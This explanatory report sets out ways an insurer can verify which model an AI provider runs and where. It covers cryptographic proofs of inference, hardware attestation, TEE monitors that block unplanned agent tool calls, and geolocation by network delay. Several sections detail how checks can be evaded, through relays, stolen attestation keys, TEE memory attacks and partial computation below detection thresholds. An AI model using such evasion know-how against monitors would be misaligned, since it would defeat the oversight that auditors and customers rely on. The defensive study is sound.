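FlashProve's mathematics has had more scrutiny than its software. The team proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the protocol hides the weights and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement. The guarantee covers a slow reference verifier written in Lean but not the fast C++ program that customers would normally use, although the two agreed on every test proof. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. According to Ticong, the code is described in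 its repository as an unmaintained research artefact, and Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use it in its commercial services.

### The model in the proof and the model in service

The biggest obstacle to using FlashProve in an audit is that it proves a slightly different model from the one that services run. Proof systems work with whole numbers and exact rules, while services use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies from server to server. Anthropic therefore made an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, which replaces floating-point steps with whole-number arithmetic and lookup tables.

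The two versions usually produce the same next token, but not often enough for a whole reply to match. Solberg reports that the integer version's most probable token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If differences were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. Ticong reports a direct test in which none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point service matched the integer version's most probable token at every position. An honest provider serving its usual model would therefore fail a strict check on almost every long reply.

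FlashProve has a more lenient setting, which accepts tokens that the integer version ranks slightly below its first choice. An auditor would need to know how lenient it is, because text from a similar model might pass too. Passing doesn't establish how the provider generated the text, because the provider could write a reply with a cheap model and keep it only if it met the limits, much as it could compute a genuine fingerprint for text from another model.

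The provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to its customers. Solberg designed Sable for this. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, where the reply ends, and any random choices, which depend on a seed the provider didn't choose alone. On one GPU, Sable proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds.

Customers would get a slightly less accurate model. On Wikipedia texts, the most probable token in Sable's integer version matched that of the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary 8-bit version. The loss was much smaller on complete tasks. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 83.2% for the 16-bit model, and 88.0% against 88.6% on school mathematics problems. None of these tests cover German medical reports, so the insurer would have to decide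 whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable for them.

A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 US cents in GPU time. In the insurer's invented invoice, an average sub-agent call costs about a tenth of a cent, so proving every call would cost more than 50 times as much as the calls. Each proof also takes up 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proving and checking a few hundred selected calls is manageable.

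Sable doesn't hide a model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal those of a closed model, so Sable currently suits only open-weight models. An auditor can also check those models by re-running them, which takes much less computation. A Sable proof would mainly help when the customer can't run a 32-billion-weight model, or when a third party that trusts neither the provider nor the auditor needs an exact result.

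### Spot-checking the computation that ran

Some researchers try to prove only parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider record the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveal the values along a few random paths through the model. In tests that included Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

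FlashProve-Next applies sampling to the floating-point model that a service already runs. It is a preprint by Song, an independent researcher, and has not been peer reviewed.

The provider first commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. It serves customers with its normal software, which saves intermediate values. After each response, the provider commits to those values, and a hash of the commitment selects random blocks of the computation, such as part of one matrix multiplication. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, allowing for the rounding expected from its hardware. Each check starts from the values recorded for that block, so small rounding differences can't build up over the whole response as they do between a floating-point model and an integer version.

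If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the provider has to prove k random blocks, the chance of catching it is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − σ)^k

Checking ten random blocks has a 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9%, chance of finding an error if half the computation is wrong, but only about a 65% chance if a tenth is wrong.

In practice, Song requires many more blocks, because the provider can retry the selection. If the hash selects blocks that would expose it, the provider can change a random value in its commitment to get a new hash. Song assumes up to 2^64 attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2^−40. When half the computation is wrong, each extra block halves the provider's chance, so 105 blocks reduce it to 2^−105 per attempt and 2^−41 over all attempts. Song requires 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in total. If an outsider such as the auditor supplies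 the random seed after the provider has committed, 153 are enough, though Song also accepts a higher chance of error in that case.

Song defines σ as the smallest share of bad computation that the system guarantees to catch, and lowering it makes the proof more expensive.

| Threshold σ | Samples per response | Approximate proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 315 | 1 |
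| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song's guarantee doesn't cover errors below a threshold, which by default is half the computation, so the formula doesn't show that random checks would catch a share of 49% almost as reliably as 50%. Song warns that a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, on every response and still have its proofs accepted.

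Song argues that the usual ways providers save money would exceed the threshold. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong, and compressing all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the measured blocks wrong. Mixing two models within a response would mean keeping both in memory and would save at most half the cost. This is a reasonable defence against replacing the whole model, but it helps the insurer less against reduced precision, because a provider that had promised 16-bit weights could compress a little under half the model without breaching the default guarantee.

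Long prompts leave another gap. A model processes them by comparing each token with many earlier ones, and a provider can skip the comparisons that barely affect the result. The effect may be no larger than ordinary rounding, so the checks have to allow it. In tests on Qwen3-4B, Song estimated that a provider could save at most 12 to 15% of the computation this way at about 4,000 tokens, but 34 to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more intermediate value lowered the estimate for the longer prompts to 19 to 37%. The insurer would be paying for work that the provider hadn't done, though it may not mind if the response is just as good.

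The prototype is still small-scale. Song generated full-response proofs with 153 samples for Qwen3-0.6B, a model more than 600 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. Generating a proof took about 103 times as long as generating the response, so Song suggests committing to every response but proving only about 1% of them. A 4-billion-weight model has been tested with only six samples so far. For a 30-billion-weight model, Song proved individual parts of the computation with the weights visible.

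Its tests on honest computation are more encouraging, because the rounding allowance never rejected an honest result across about 3.8 million blocks and rows of numbers from five models. In a separate test with a reduced number of samples, the system accepted an honest response and rejected all 13 cheating attempts, including compressed weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. However, Song designed both the system and the attacks, and hasn't finished the mathematical proof that the newest version hides the weights. A closed-weight provider would want that proof and an outside review before using the system.

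### Location and unchecked calls

None of these methods shows where the model ran. An auditor who replays a response gets the same gaps whether the provider ran the model in Frankfurt or Dublin. Song writes that a FlashProve-Next proof establishes that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which GPU ran it. A provider could answer the insurer's call in Ireland and later generate the proof in Germany.

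For open-weight models, the methods can't identify which company ran the model either. If the gateway passed a call to an unapproved provider that ran the right model at the right precision, the response would pass every check. The auditor would still need the gateway's logs or signed receipts to identify the provider.

A valid result for one call also doesn't show that the provider handled other calls the same way. If the insurer asked for a proof when it sent a request, the provider could use the named model for that request and a cheaper one for the rest. The provider should therefore have to commit to every response as it sends it, through a fingerprint or a record of intermediate values, and the auditor should later choose calls at random to check. A provider that had cheated on a selected call couldn't then go back and run it properly. The auditor could reasonably generalize from this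 sample to the other calls the provider had committed to, but not to calls that the vendor's sub-agent sent through another company.

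## Hardware attestation of the model and its software

An inference provider can also have its processors sign a record, called an attestation, of the software they loaded. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. Attestation takes far less computation than cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware, and it works even when the auditor can't see the weights, but the auditor has to trust the chipmakers.

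### How a processor attests

Suppose an inference provider runs the sub-agents' open-weight model on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) run a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that uses part of a physical one) inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the provider's other software never receives. Attestation then takes four steps.

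1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents and stores the hash, called a measurement, in a register that the provider can't overwrite. Software that loads later, such as the operating system, can add its hash to further registers. These registers work like a hash chain, so later software can't erase an earlier entry.
2. The verifier, usually software belonging to the customer or the auditor, sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
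3. The virtual machine puts the nonce in a 64-byte field, and protected Intel software signs that field together with the measurements. The signed result is a quote.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the values that the approved software should produce.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the core of this as:

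attestation = signature over (hash of the code, nonce), made with a key that the hardware protects

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains why a verifier can trust that key. One protected Intel program creates it, and a second signs it with another key, which is specific to the processor and certified by Intel. A verifier who follows these signatures back to Intel can conclude that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote.

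The quote covers only the virtual machine, but most of the model's computation happens on the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its link with the processor and produces its own signed attestation report. It releases the session keys only after that report passes verification.

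### Tying the machine to one response

After these steps, the auditor knows what software the machine started, but not which model answered or whether a particular response came from that machine. The model is still unknown because the software loads the weights later, as ordinary data. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) adds steps to establish both. It describes a design for a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment where regulators can examine an AI system before its release, but a provider with paying customers could use the same steps.

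When a run begins, the attested software hashes the model's weights and creates a signing key inside the TEE. It puts the matching public key in the hardware attestation. For each model call, it signs a hash of the weights, the request and the response, along with the GPU's attestation. A dishonest provider could exploit the omission of any of these steps.

| Missing step | What the provider could do |
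|---|---|
| Hash the weights | Run a smaller or more compressed model on the approved software |
| Name the signing key in the attestation | Sign responses on an ordinary server with a key of its own |
| Include the request in the signature | Present a genuine response as the answer to a different request |
| Include the response in the signature | Attach a genuine attestation to text from another machine |
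| Include the GPU's attestation | Send the computation to an unprotected GPU and alter it there |

For the sub-agents' model, the auditor can download the published weights, hash them and compare the result with the attested hash. A 4-bit file has a different hash from a 16-bit one, so this check could reveal compression. Identical files can still run at different precisions, so the measurements also need to cover the software's settings. An honest provider that has repackaged the weights will also get a different hash, so it should publish the conversion steps for the auditor to repeat.

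KNOX also attests to what an agent does. A planning model first lists, in order, the tool calls the task should need. A monitor inside the TEE compares each call the agent proposes with the next one on the list, blocks any that differ and records the decision. In tests with three models, it blocked every deviation and allowed every expected call. But the tools were placeholder functions, and an exact comparison should give perfect results anyway. A fixed list might suit the insurer's routine claims, but an agent often has to choose its next step based on what it has just read.

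A second check uses a language model to judge whether sending data to an outside recipient would break the GDPR or HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The check blocked between 81.8% and 100% of the unlawful disclosures and allowed between 90% and 96% of the lawful ones, depending on which model ran the agent. The attestation establishes which judge model produced the verdict, but not that the verdict was right. Duddu and colleagues also acknowledge that the quote can't confirm that the operating system's restrictions for each task were in place, because it covers the state at launch.

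In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested a similar link between a record of an agent's action and the state of the machine running the agent. The experiment used a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that records which software a computer starts. The verifier accepted a correct record, detected a changed model measurement, and rejected an old quote (a signed report from the chip) and a forged action. But the experiment emulated the chip in software and used an arbitrary value in place of a model's hash. Sokolov therefore presents the result as evidence that the method is feasible, not as a guarantee of hardware security.

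### What the verifier should check

A valid signature on a quote still leaves the verifier with several things to confirm.

1. The quote contains the verifier's own nonce. Without one, the provider could reuse a quote from a day when the machine was running the approved software.
2. The manufacturers still accept the firmware. They revoke versions with known flaws, and some flaws have been serious. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ÆPIC Leak, an error in Intel processors that let an attacker forge attestations using software alone.
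3. The provider has published the source code of the measured software, and anyone who builds it gets the same measurement. If the expected value comes only from the provider, a match establishes little more than that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, puts it.
4. The GPU's report belongs to the same machine as the processor's quote. Otherwise a provider could combine genuine reports from two machines, only one of which handled the request.
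5. The encrypted connection ends inside the TEE. The attested software can create the connection's key itself and name it in the quote, which lets the customer's program confirm that nobody decrypts the request on the way.

The insurer would have trouble with the last check, because its gateway normally decrypts each request before choosing a provider. The sub-agent could encrypt the request for the provider's TEE and leave only the routing details readable, but it would then have to add the insurer's standard instructions itself, because the gateway couldn't. If the gateway reads and changes the request, the TEE's signature will cover the changed version, so the insurer would also need ordinary signed receipts from the gateway to link that version to the original.

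A quote that passes every check shows that the approved software started, but not that it works properly. Attestation would probably not have revealed the compiler fault that affected some of Anthropic's servers in 2025, since they were running the intended model on the intended software. A TEE also doesn't control what the model writes. A model can repeat a claimant's diagnosis to someone who shouldn't see it, even if the machine's operator never could. Duddu and He therefore train models in their Trusted Model Environment to resist requests for private details, and add a monitor that rewrites any answer still containing them. They report negligible leakage and a drop of less than six percentage points on other tasks.

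### Certifying a model with secret weights

The auditor can't download the parent agent's closed-weight model, so a hash of its weights means little on its own. Imamura's *Attestable Audit* proposes a way for an examiner to make the hash meaningful without anyone publishing the weights.

The examiner publishes a testing program that runs inside a TEE. There it hashes the developer's weights and tests the model, for example on how well it resists instructions hidden in documents. The hardware signs a certificate that contains the hash, the test settings and the results. When the insurer later calls the model, the attested server reports the hash of the weights it loaded. If that hash matches the one in the certificate, the insurer knows that the model answering its calls is the one that got those results. The examiner and the insurer see the hash of the weights but not the weights themselves.

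The certificate doesn't establish the model's name, so the developer would also have to publish which hash belongs to which model. Even without that list, the insurer could use the hash to detect changes. If the server reported one hash in January and another in March, the developer had replaced or altered the weights, even if it hadn't announced an update.

A developer could run many tests and show customers only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify the tests they require. A certificate becomes invalid if the manufacturer later revokes the firmware the test ran on, and the examiner then has to repeat the test on an updated machine.

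The method for secret weights is still a sketch. Imamura, who works for the Japanese company Acompany, built a prototype that runs inside an older Intel TEE and scans Python programs for security flaws. Testing a large language model would require a TEE that includes a GPU.

### What attestation costs

Signing adds almost no running time. In KNOX, a hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds and a signature with the TEE's own key about 0.1 milliseconds. All of KNOX's checks and records added less than 1% to the running time. That figure excludes the overhead of running the model in a TEE, which varies much more.

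Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one H100 with and without a TEE. With the TEE, throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by 15% when the server handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a server rented from Google Cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, throughput fell by 15% for a 7-billion-weight model and by 17.5% for a 30-billion-weight one, and the first token took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. KNOX puts the slowdown from TEEs below 7%, but one of the benchmarks it cites is the Google Cloud study, which found throughput losses more than twice as large.

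Much of the difference may come from software. On NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with unsuitable settings. Each instruction to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds. In their simplified test, the software sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, and the TEE made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled those instructions into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure, though they say NVIDIA independently reports a similar result.

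The insurer could afford even the higher figures. If the gateway's invented quarterly bill of €678 rose in proportion to the extra computing capacity, the losses on Google Cloud would add about €120 to €143, and losses of 1 to 3% would add €7 to €21.

### Where an insurer can get attested computing

By late 2026, companies could rent the hardware from the largest cloud providers. Google Cloud offers virtual machines that combine TDX with an H100, and Duddu and He write that Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services also offer TEEs that can run large models. The insurer could rent such a machine and run the open-weight model on it. The attestation would protect the insurer against the cloud company, and the insurer would control the serving software. But the insurer would also have to maintain that software and pay for the machine even when no claims were coming in.

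An insurer that prefers a ready-made service needs a provider that offers attestations to its customers, uses open-source serving software, and lets customers obtain and check the hashes of its models. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the main obstacle was adoption by providers. A service sold as "confidential" might attest only the virtual machine, which would give the claimants' data some protection but would not establish which model answered.

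The insurer should therefore read the provider's attestation documentation before signing a contract. The documentation should state whether the attestation covers the GPU, the model weights, and the serving software and its settings, and whether the TEE signs each response. The insurer should also ask for a sample attestation quote and try to verify it independently, because a web page that displays "verified" is only the provider's own statement. If the attestation comes from a gateway, the insurer needs to know whether it covers the gateway's machine or the model provider's, since an attested gateway can still forward requests to an unattested provider.

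### Physical attacks on TEEs

The main objection to attestation is that someone with access to the machine can steal the key that signs the quotes. Researchers published two practical attacks of this kind in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both place a small device between the computer's memory modules and their slots. Because current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, an attacker can learn secrets from repeated patterns without breaking the encryption. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

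A provider with a stolen key could run any model on any machine and sign a quote that falsely identifies the model as the approved one. The nonce, the measurements and the signature would all look correct. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that such an attack "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

Rezabek and colleagues report that Intel and AMD, which makes a competing TEE, have responded in security advisories that their products don't guarantee protection against these attacks, which use devices to tamper with the memory connection. The encryption is meant to stop malicious software on the same machine and passive physical attacks, such as removing memory modules and reading their data. KNOX also excludes physical attacks, and its guarantees would cover them only once manufacturers had built defences.

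The reply is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears other tenants of the same cloud or hackers who have broken into its software. It's less satisfactory for an auditor, because the company under audit may own the machines. An update can't easily fix the weakness, since the memory encryption is built into the processor. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for new hardware unrealistic as of 2026, and notes that Intel had a consumer version of its TEE that resisted these attacks but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

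The manufacturers are another possible weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design would prevent a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake TEE. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, which might matter to an insurer that chose German processing to limit foreign governments' access to its data.

Attestation is still useful to the insurer. A provider that wanted to save money with a 4-bit model would have to tamper with its hardware and forge signatures, a much more deliberate fraud than changing a setting. Imamura recommends that a company with no reason to cheat should host the machines that issue certificates, and suggests large cloud providers, which keep outsiders away from their hardware. The same reasoning applies to the machines that answer the insurer's calls. The inference provider's staff can reach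 the memory slots if the machines are in its own building, but probably can't if it rents them in a large cloud company's data centre. The auditor can't determine which is the case from the quote, because it doesn't include the processor's location.

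## Bounding a machine's location by network delay

For many rented models, the only evidence of where they run is the region the customer chose when setting up the service. An auditor can test that evidence by timing a machine's reply to a message, because a machine that replies within a few milliseconds can't be far away. This works for machines the auditor can reach directly, but testing a model behind a provider's front-end server requires the provider's help.

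### What providers promise about regions

A region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt. Providers make separate promises about where they store a customer's data and where they run the model. The insurer's contract requires processing in Germany, so a promise about storage alone wouldn't satisfy it.

| Service and setting | Where the provider stores data | Where the model may run |
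|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, Global | The geography the customer chose | Any Azure region in the world |
| Microsoft Foundry, Data Zone (EU) | The geography the customer chose | Any region in the zone |
| Microsoft Foundry, Standard | The geography the customer chose | Any region in that geography |
| Amazon Bedrock, geographic profile | The region that received the request, with some exceptions | Any region on the profile's list |
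| Google Cloud, global endpoint | The location the customer chose | Anywhere, and the customer can't find out where |
| Google Cloud, jurisdictional endpoint | The location the customer chose | Anywhere in that jurisdiction |

According to Microsoft, the EU zone in Foundry, its service for renting models, covered regions in nine countries in May 2026, including Norway and Switzerland, which aren't EU members. The company says it may add more without notice. But its data privacy page describes the zone as EU member states only.

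The Standard setting comes closest to what the insurer needs, but it limits processing to a geography rather than a single data centre. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *If You Pick Azure's Data Zone, How Much Actually Stays in Japan?* that Microsoft could process a Tokyo customer's requests in Osaka. Tighter limits also leave customers with fewer models. On 6 September 2026, Hamamoto counted 37 OpenAI entries for the Tokyo region under Global Standard and five under Standard, three of which only convert text into numbers for searching. Customers who reserved capacity in advance had 15 to choose from. Some models had no European option. In July, for example, the only data zone for Claude on Foundry was in the United States (InfoQ, 2026).

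Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes the source Region, which receives a request, from the destination Region, which runs the model. Customers of its Bedrock service can choose a geographic profile, such as one for the EU, or a global one, which AWS says is about 10% cheaper. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* states that data is stored only in the source Region, although prompts and outputs may leave it during processing. But AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* says that AWS may store prompts and outputs in some destination Regions to detect abuse.

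The same page warns customers not to rely on the geographic prefix in a profile's name. They should request the list of destinations from every source Region they use, because the lists can differ. The insurer couldn't restrict a European profile to Germany by blocking the other countries, because a request fails if the customer has blocked any destination on the profile's list. The insurer would instead need a model that AWS offers within a single German Region.

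For each cross-Region request, AWS records the Region that processed it in the "inferenceRegion" field of the customer's log. The insurer could copy this value into the region field of its own call log. The value is still AWS's statement, and if the gateway holds the Bedrock account, the insurer has to ask the gateway for the log.

According to Google Cloud, the endpoint a customer calls determines where the model runs, regardless of where the customer chose to store data. It tells customers who need processing to stay in a particular location to avoid its global endpoint, because they can't control or know which region handles a request. Google Cloud also lists the regional endpoints that come with a guarantee of where processing happens. Its other regional endpoints, which support older models, have no such guarantee.

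### Why an IP address lookup is weak evidence

The insurer could look up the location of the IP address that answered, the number that identifies a server on the internet. Lookup services rely largely on registration records and what network operators report, but an operator can register a block of addresses in one country and use it in another. Large companies also use one address in many cities at once, so that each user reaches the nearest machine. If a service is behind Cloudflare, as Poison Claude's website was, the lookup would give a location for Cloudflare's address, not for the machine behind it.

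Reported locations can be wrong even when nobody has a reason to lie. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed a server from 169 measuring devices with registered locations. One device got an answer in less than a millisecond, although its registered location was too far from the server for any signal to make the trip in that time.

### Turning delay into distance

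The round-trip time is how long a message takes to reach a machine and come back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about two-thirds of that in glass fibre, or 200 km. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the machine can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. As a formula, the greatest possible distance is:

r = ½ × RTT × κc

RTT is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ (about 2/3) is the fraction of that speed that signals reach in fibre. Cables rarely run straight and routers take time to forward messages, so the machine is usually much closer than r.

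The choice of κ assumes ordinary fibre, but signals travel at nearly the full speed of light by radio or through newer hollow-core fibres. An auditor can set κ to 1 to get a limit that no provider could beat, which is 150 km per millisecond.

Suppose the insurer's auditor measures a round-trip delay of 4 milliseconds from Frankfurt to a machine that should be in Germany. With κ at 2/3, the machine is within 400 km of Frankfurt. That circle includes Amsterdam, Brussels and Zurich, so the measurement doesn't show that the machine is in Germany. A delay of 1 millisecond would, because it puts the machine within 100 km of Frankfurt, and the nearest foreign territory, in France, is well beyond that.

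The auditor can also narrow the area by measuring from other cities. Suppose the round trip takes 4 milliseconds from Berlin and 3.5 milliseconds from Düsseldorf. The machine must be within 400 km of Frankfurt, 400 km of Berlin and 350 km of Düsseldorf. The Berlin circle excludes the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Switzerland and Austria. The Frankfurt circle excludes Poland and Denmark, and the Düsseldorf circle excludes the Czech Republic. The three circles overlap only inside Germany, in an area that includes Hanover.

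Measurements like these can also disprove a claim. If the provider had said that the machine was in Frankfurt, the Berlin result would contradict it, because a message over ordinary fibre needs at least 4.2 milliseconds to go from Berlin to Frankfurt and back. The result would not contradict the claim if κ were 1, so the auditor should ask the provider about its network before reporting the contradiction as a finding.

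### Why delay works in only one direction

A provider can make a machine look further away by delaying its answer, but it can't make the machine look closer, because the signal still has to make the trip. A short round trip therefore proves that the machine is near, but a long one doesn't show where it is, since the machine may be on another continent or in the next building behind a slow connection. The auditor's message should contain a random number that the machine has to return, so that the machine can't answer before the message arrives.

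Some older methods ignored this difference. *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing* (Abbas and Aslam, 2023) describes one in which several auditors question a cloud provider and assume that its data centre is near whichever auditor gets the fastest answer. The provider can defeat this method by delaying its answers to all but one auditor.

Suppose a machine in Dublin answers an auditor in London in 6 milliseconds and one in Frankfurt in 12. If the provider adds 20 milliseconds to its answers to London, Frankfurt gets the fastest answer, and a method that places the machine near the auditor with the fastest answer wrongly puts it in Germany. The distance bound avoids this mistake. A 12-millisecond round trip shows only that the machine is within 1,200 km of Frankfurt. That area includes Dublin, so the auditor would conclude that the evidence is too weak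 to locate the machine.

### Locating rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay tested the bound on GPUs they rented from cloud companies. They first measured network delay from 30 fixed points to a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The smallest circle calculated from these delays had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine false locations, including Sydney, Tokyo and New York, but not Reykjavik. To rule out Reykjavik, they had to use information about which company's network the machine was on, which is much like an IP lookup.

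They got far better results from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. One rented machine, with an NVIDIA B200 GPU, didn't answer ordinary pings, so they timed connections to an open port instead. Of the 169 devices that got an answer, they discarded the one with the impossible registered location. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

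The nearest device measured 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of it. An auditor should rely on the 79 km limit because it comes from a single measurement, whereas the 44 km figure depends on how the researchers combined the measurements. The 79 km limit depends on the device being where its owner registered it, though an error of more than a few dozen kilometres would probably have conflicted with the other measurements. RIPE Atlas publishes the measurements under a reference number, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

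For a machine with an older V100 GPU, measurements from 167 devices gave a result of 270 km and again ruled out all 11 decoys. The nearest usable device was further away this time, with a circle of 298 km. Precision therefore depends on having a device close to the data centre. In a border region, a result of 270 km wouldn't show which country the machine was in.

Rejecting every decoy is also limited evidence that the method can distinguish nearby sites, because the researchers spread the decoys around the world. The insurer is more likely to need to tell Frankfurt from Amsterdam, about 365 km away, than from Sydney. The B200 result was precise enough for that, but the V100 result might not have been.

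### Fingerprinting the GPU to stop a relay

A provider could run the GPU in Ireland and put a small relay server in Germany to answer the timing messages. The measurements would be correct, but they would bound the relay's location instead of the GPU's. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by identifying the GPU from small differences in how quickly it reads its memory.

A GPU contains many small processors, each at a different distance from each part of the memory. The researchers' program makes every processor read from the same set of memory addresses and counts the clock cycles each read takes. The resulting table of times is the fingerprint. Any customer who can run software on the GPU can produce one, without special permissions or the manufacturer's help.

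The fingerprint is stable. Over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, the typical reading varied by 0.09 cycles, when an average read took about 350 cycles. The fingerprint also differs by type of chip. A B200, for example, is made of two joined pieces of silicon, and reading across the join took 30 cycles longer. The V100 showed no such division, so a provider couldn't easily pass one off as the other.

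The evidence that it can identify an individual GPU is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay compared an RTX 5090, which has 170 processors, with an RTX PRO 6000, which has 188. Their software matched all 358 processors to the right card, but an auditor could have told the cards apart by counting processors. A provider that wanted to fool an auditor would use two GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research showing that such GPUs can be told apart, but didn't test this.

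Even a perfect fingerprint would not prove where the GPU is, because the auditor collects the fingerprint and measures the network delay in separate steps. The relay in Germany could answer the timing messages while the GPU in Ireland produced its genuine fingerprint and sent it through the relay. To rule this out, the auditor would have to time the fingerprint itself, but measuring the whole chip took about 2.5 seconds on the B200, long enough for a signal to travel 250,000 km each way.

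The researchers acknowledge that someone with physical control of a machine can cut the power or refuse to run the program. They recommend hardware attestation where it is available and present their method mainly for GPUs that don't offer it.

### Why the insurer can't time its model calls

Alpay and Alpay could run their own programs on the machines they tested, but the insurer can't, because it buys only the model's responses. Its calls reach a front-end server, which forwards them to a GPU that may be elsewhere. A round trip of 1 millisecond from Frankfurt to a Bedrock endpoint would show that the front-end server was nearby, but according to AWS's documentation, a different Region may run the model. The sub-agents' calls go through the gateway first, so timing them would measure the distance to the gateway's server.

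Timing the model's response doesn't help either. If the first word arrives after 300 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 30,000 km, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Even a 50-millisecond response would allow 5,000 km, which from Frankfurt reaches well beyond Europe.

The auditor can't fix this by subtracting the model's computing time. To place the machine within 400 km, they would have to know that time to within 4 milliseconds, but it varies with the length of the prompt and how busy the server is. A dishonest provider could also use a faster chip or a smaller model, which would leave time to send the request further away.

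To get a useful bound, the insurer would need the provider to let the machine running the model answer timing messages directly. The test could have three steps.

1. Measuring points near the claimed data centre each send a new random number, which the provider passes straight to the machine.
2. The machine signs the number at once, without running the model, using a key that exists only in its trusted execution environment. It uses the same key to sign the model's responses.
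3. Each measuring point checks the signature and calculates the distance from the round-trip time.

A relay couldn't answer for the machine, because it wouldn't have the key. The common key would also link each signed response to a machine whose distance the auditor had measured. The machine would have to sign quickly, because signing time increases the distance bound. At KNOX's speeds, signing with the environment's own key would add only 10 km to the bound, while a full hardware attestation would add 400 km.

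The provider would have to support this test on every machine that might serve the insurer, and it may not want outsiders' messages reaching its GPU servers. A stolen signing key would defeat this test too, since a relay in Germany could then sign for a machine anywhere.

### Tracking AI chips for export control

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have tried to evade the restrictions by sending chips through other countries, so lawmakers and manufacturers also have reason to check where chips are. Some of the tools they are considering use the same timing method.

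NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that runs on a data centre's servers, reads operating data from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA. On NVIDIA's two newest chip generations, it also uses attestation to check that the hardware is genuine. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses communication delays and server data to assess whether they are at authorised sites.

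On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but hasn't disclosed any penalties for non-compliance. NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits, so nobody outside the company can judge how hard it would be to fool the check.

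Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department a year after enactment to set the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including location checks by ping and periodic inspections, so network timing might not be required. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a company expecting a periodic inspection could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived.

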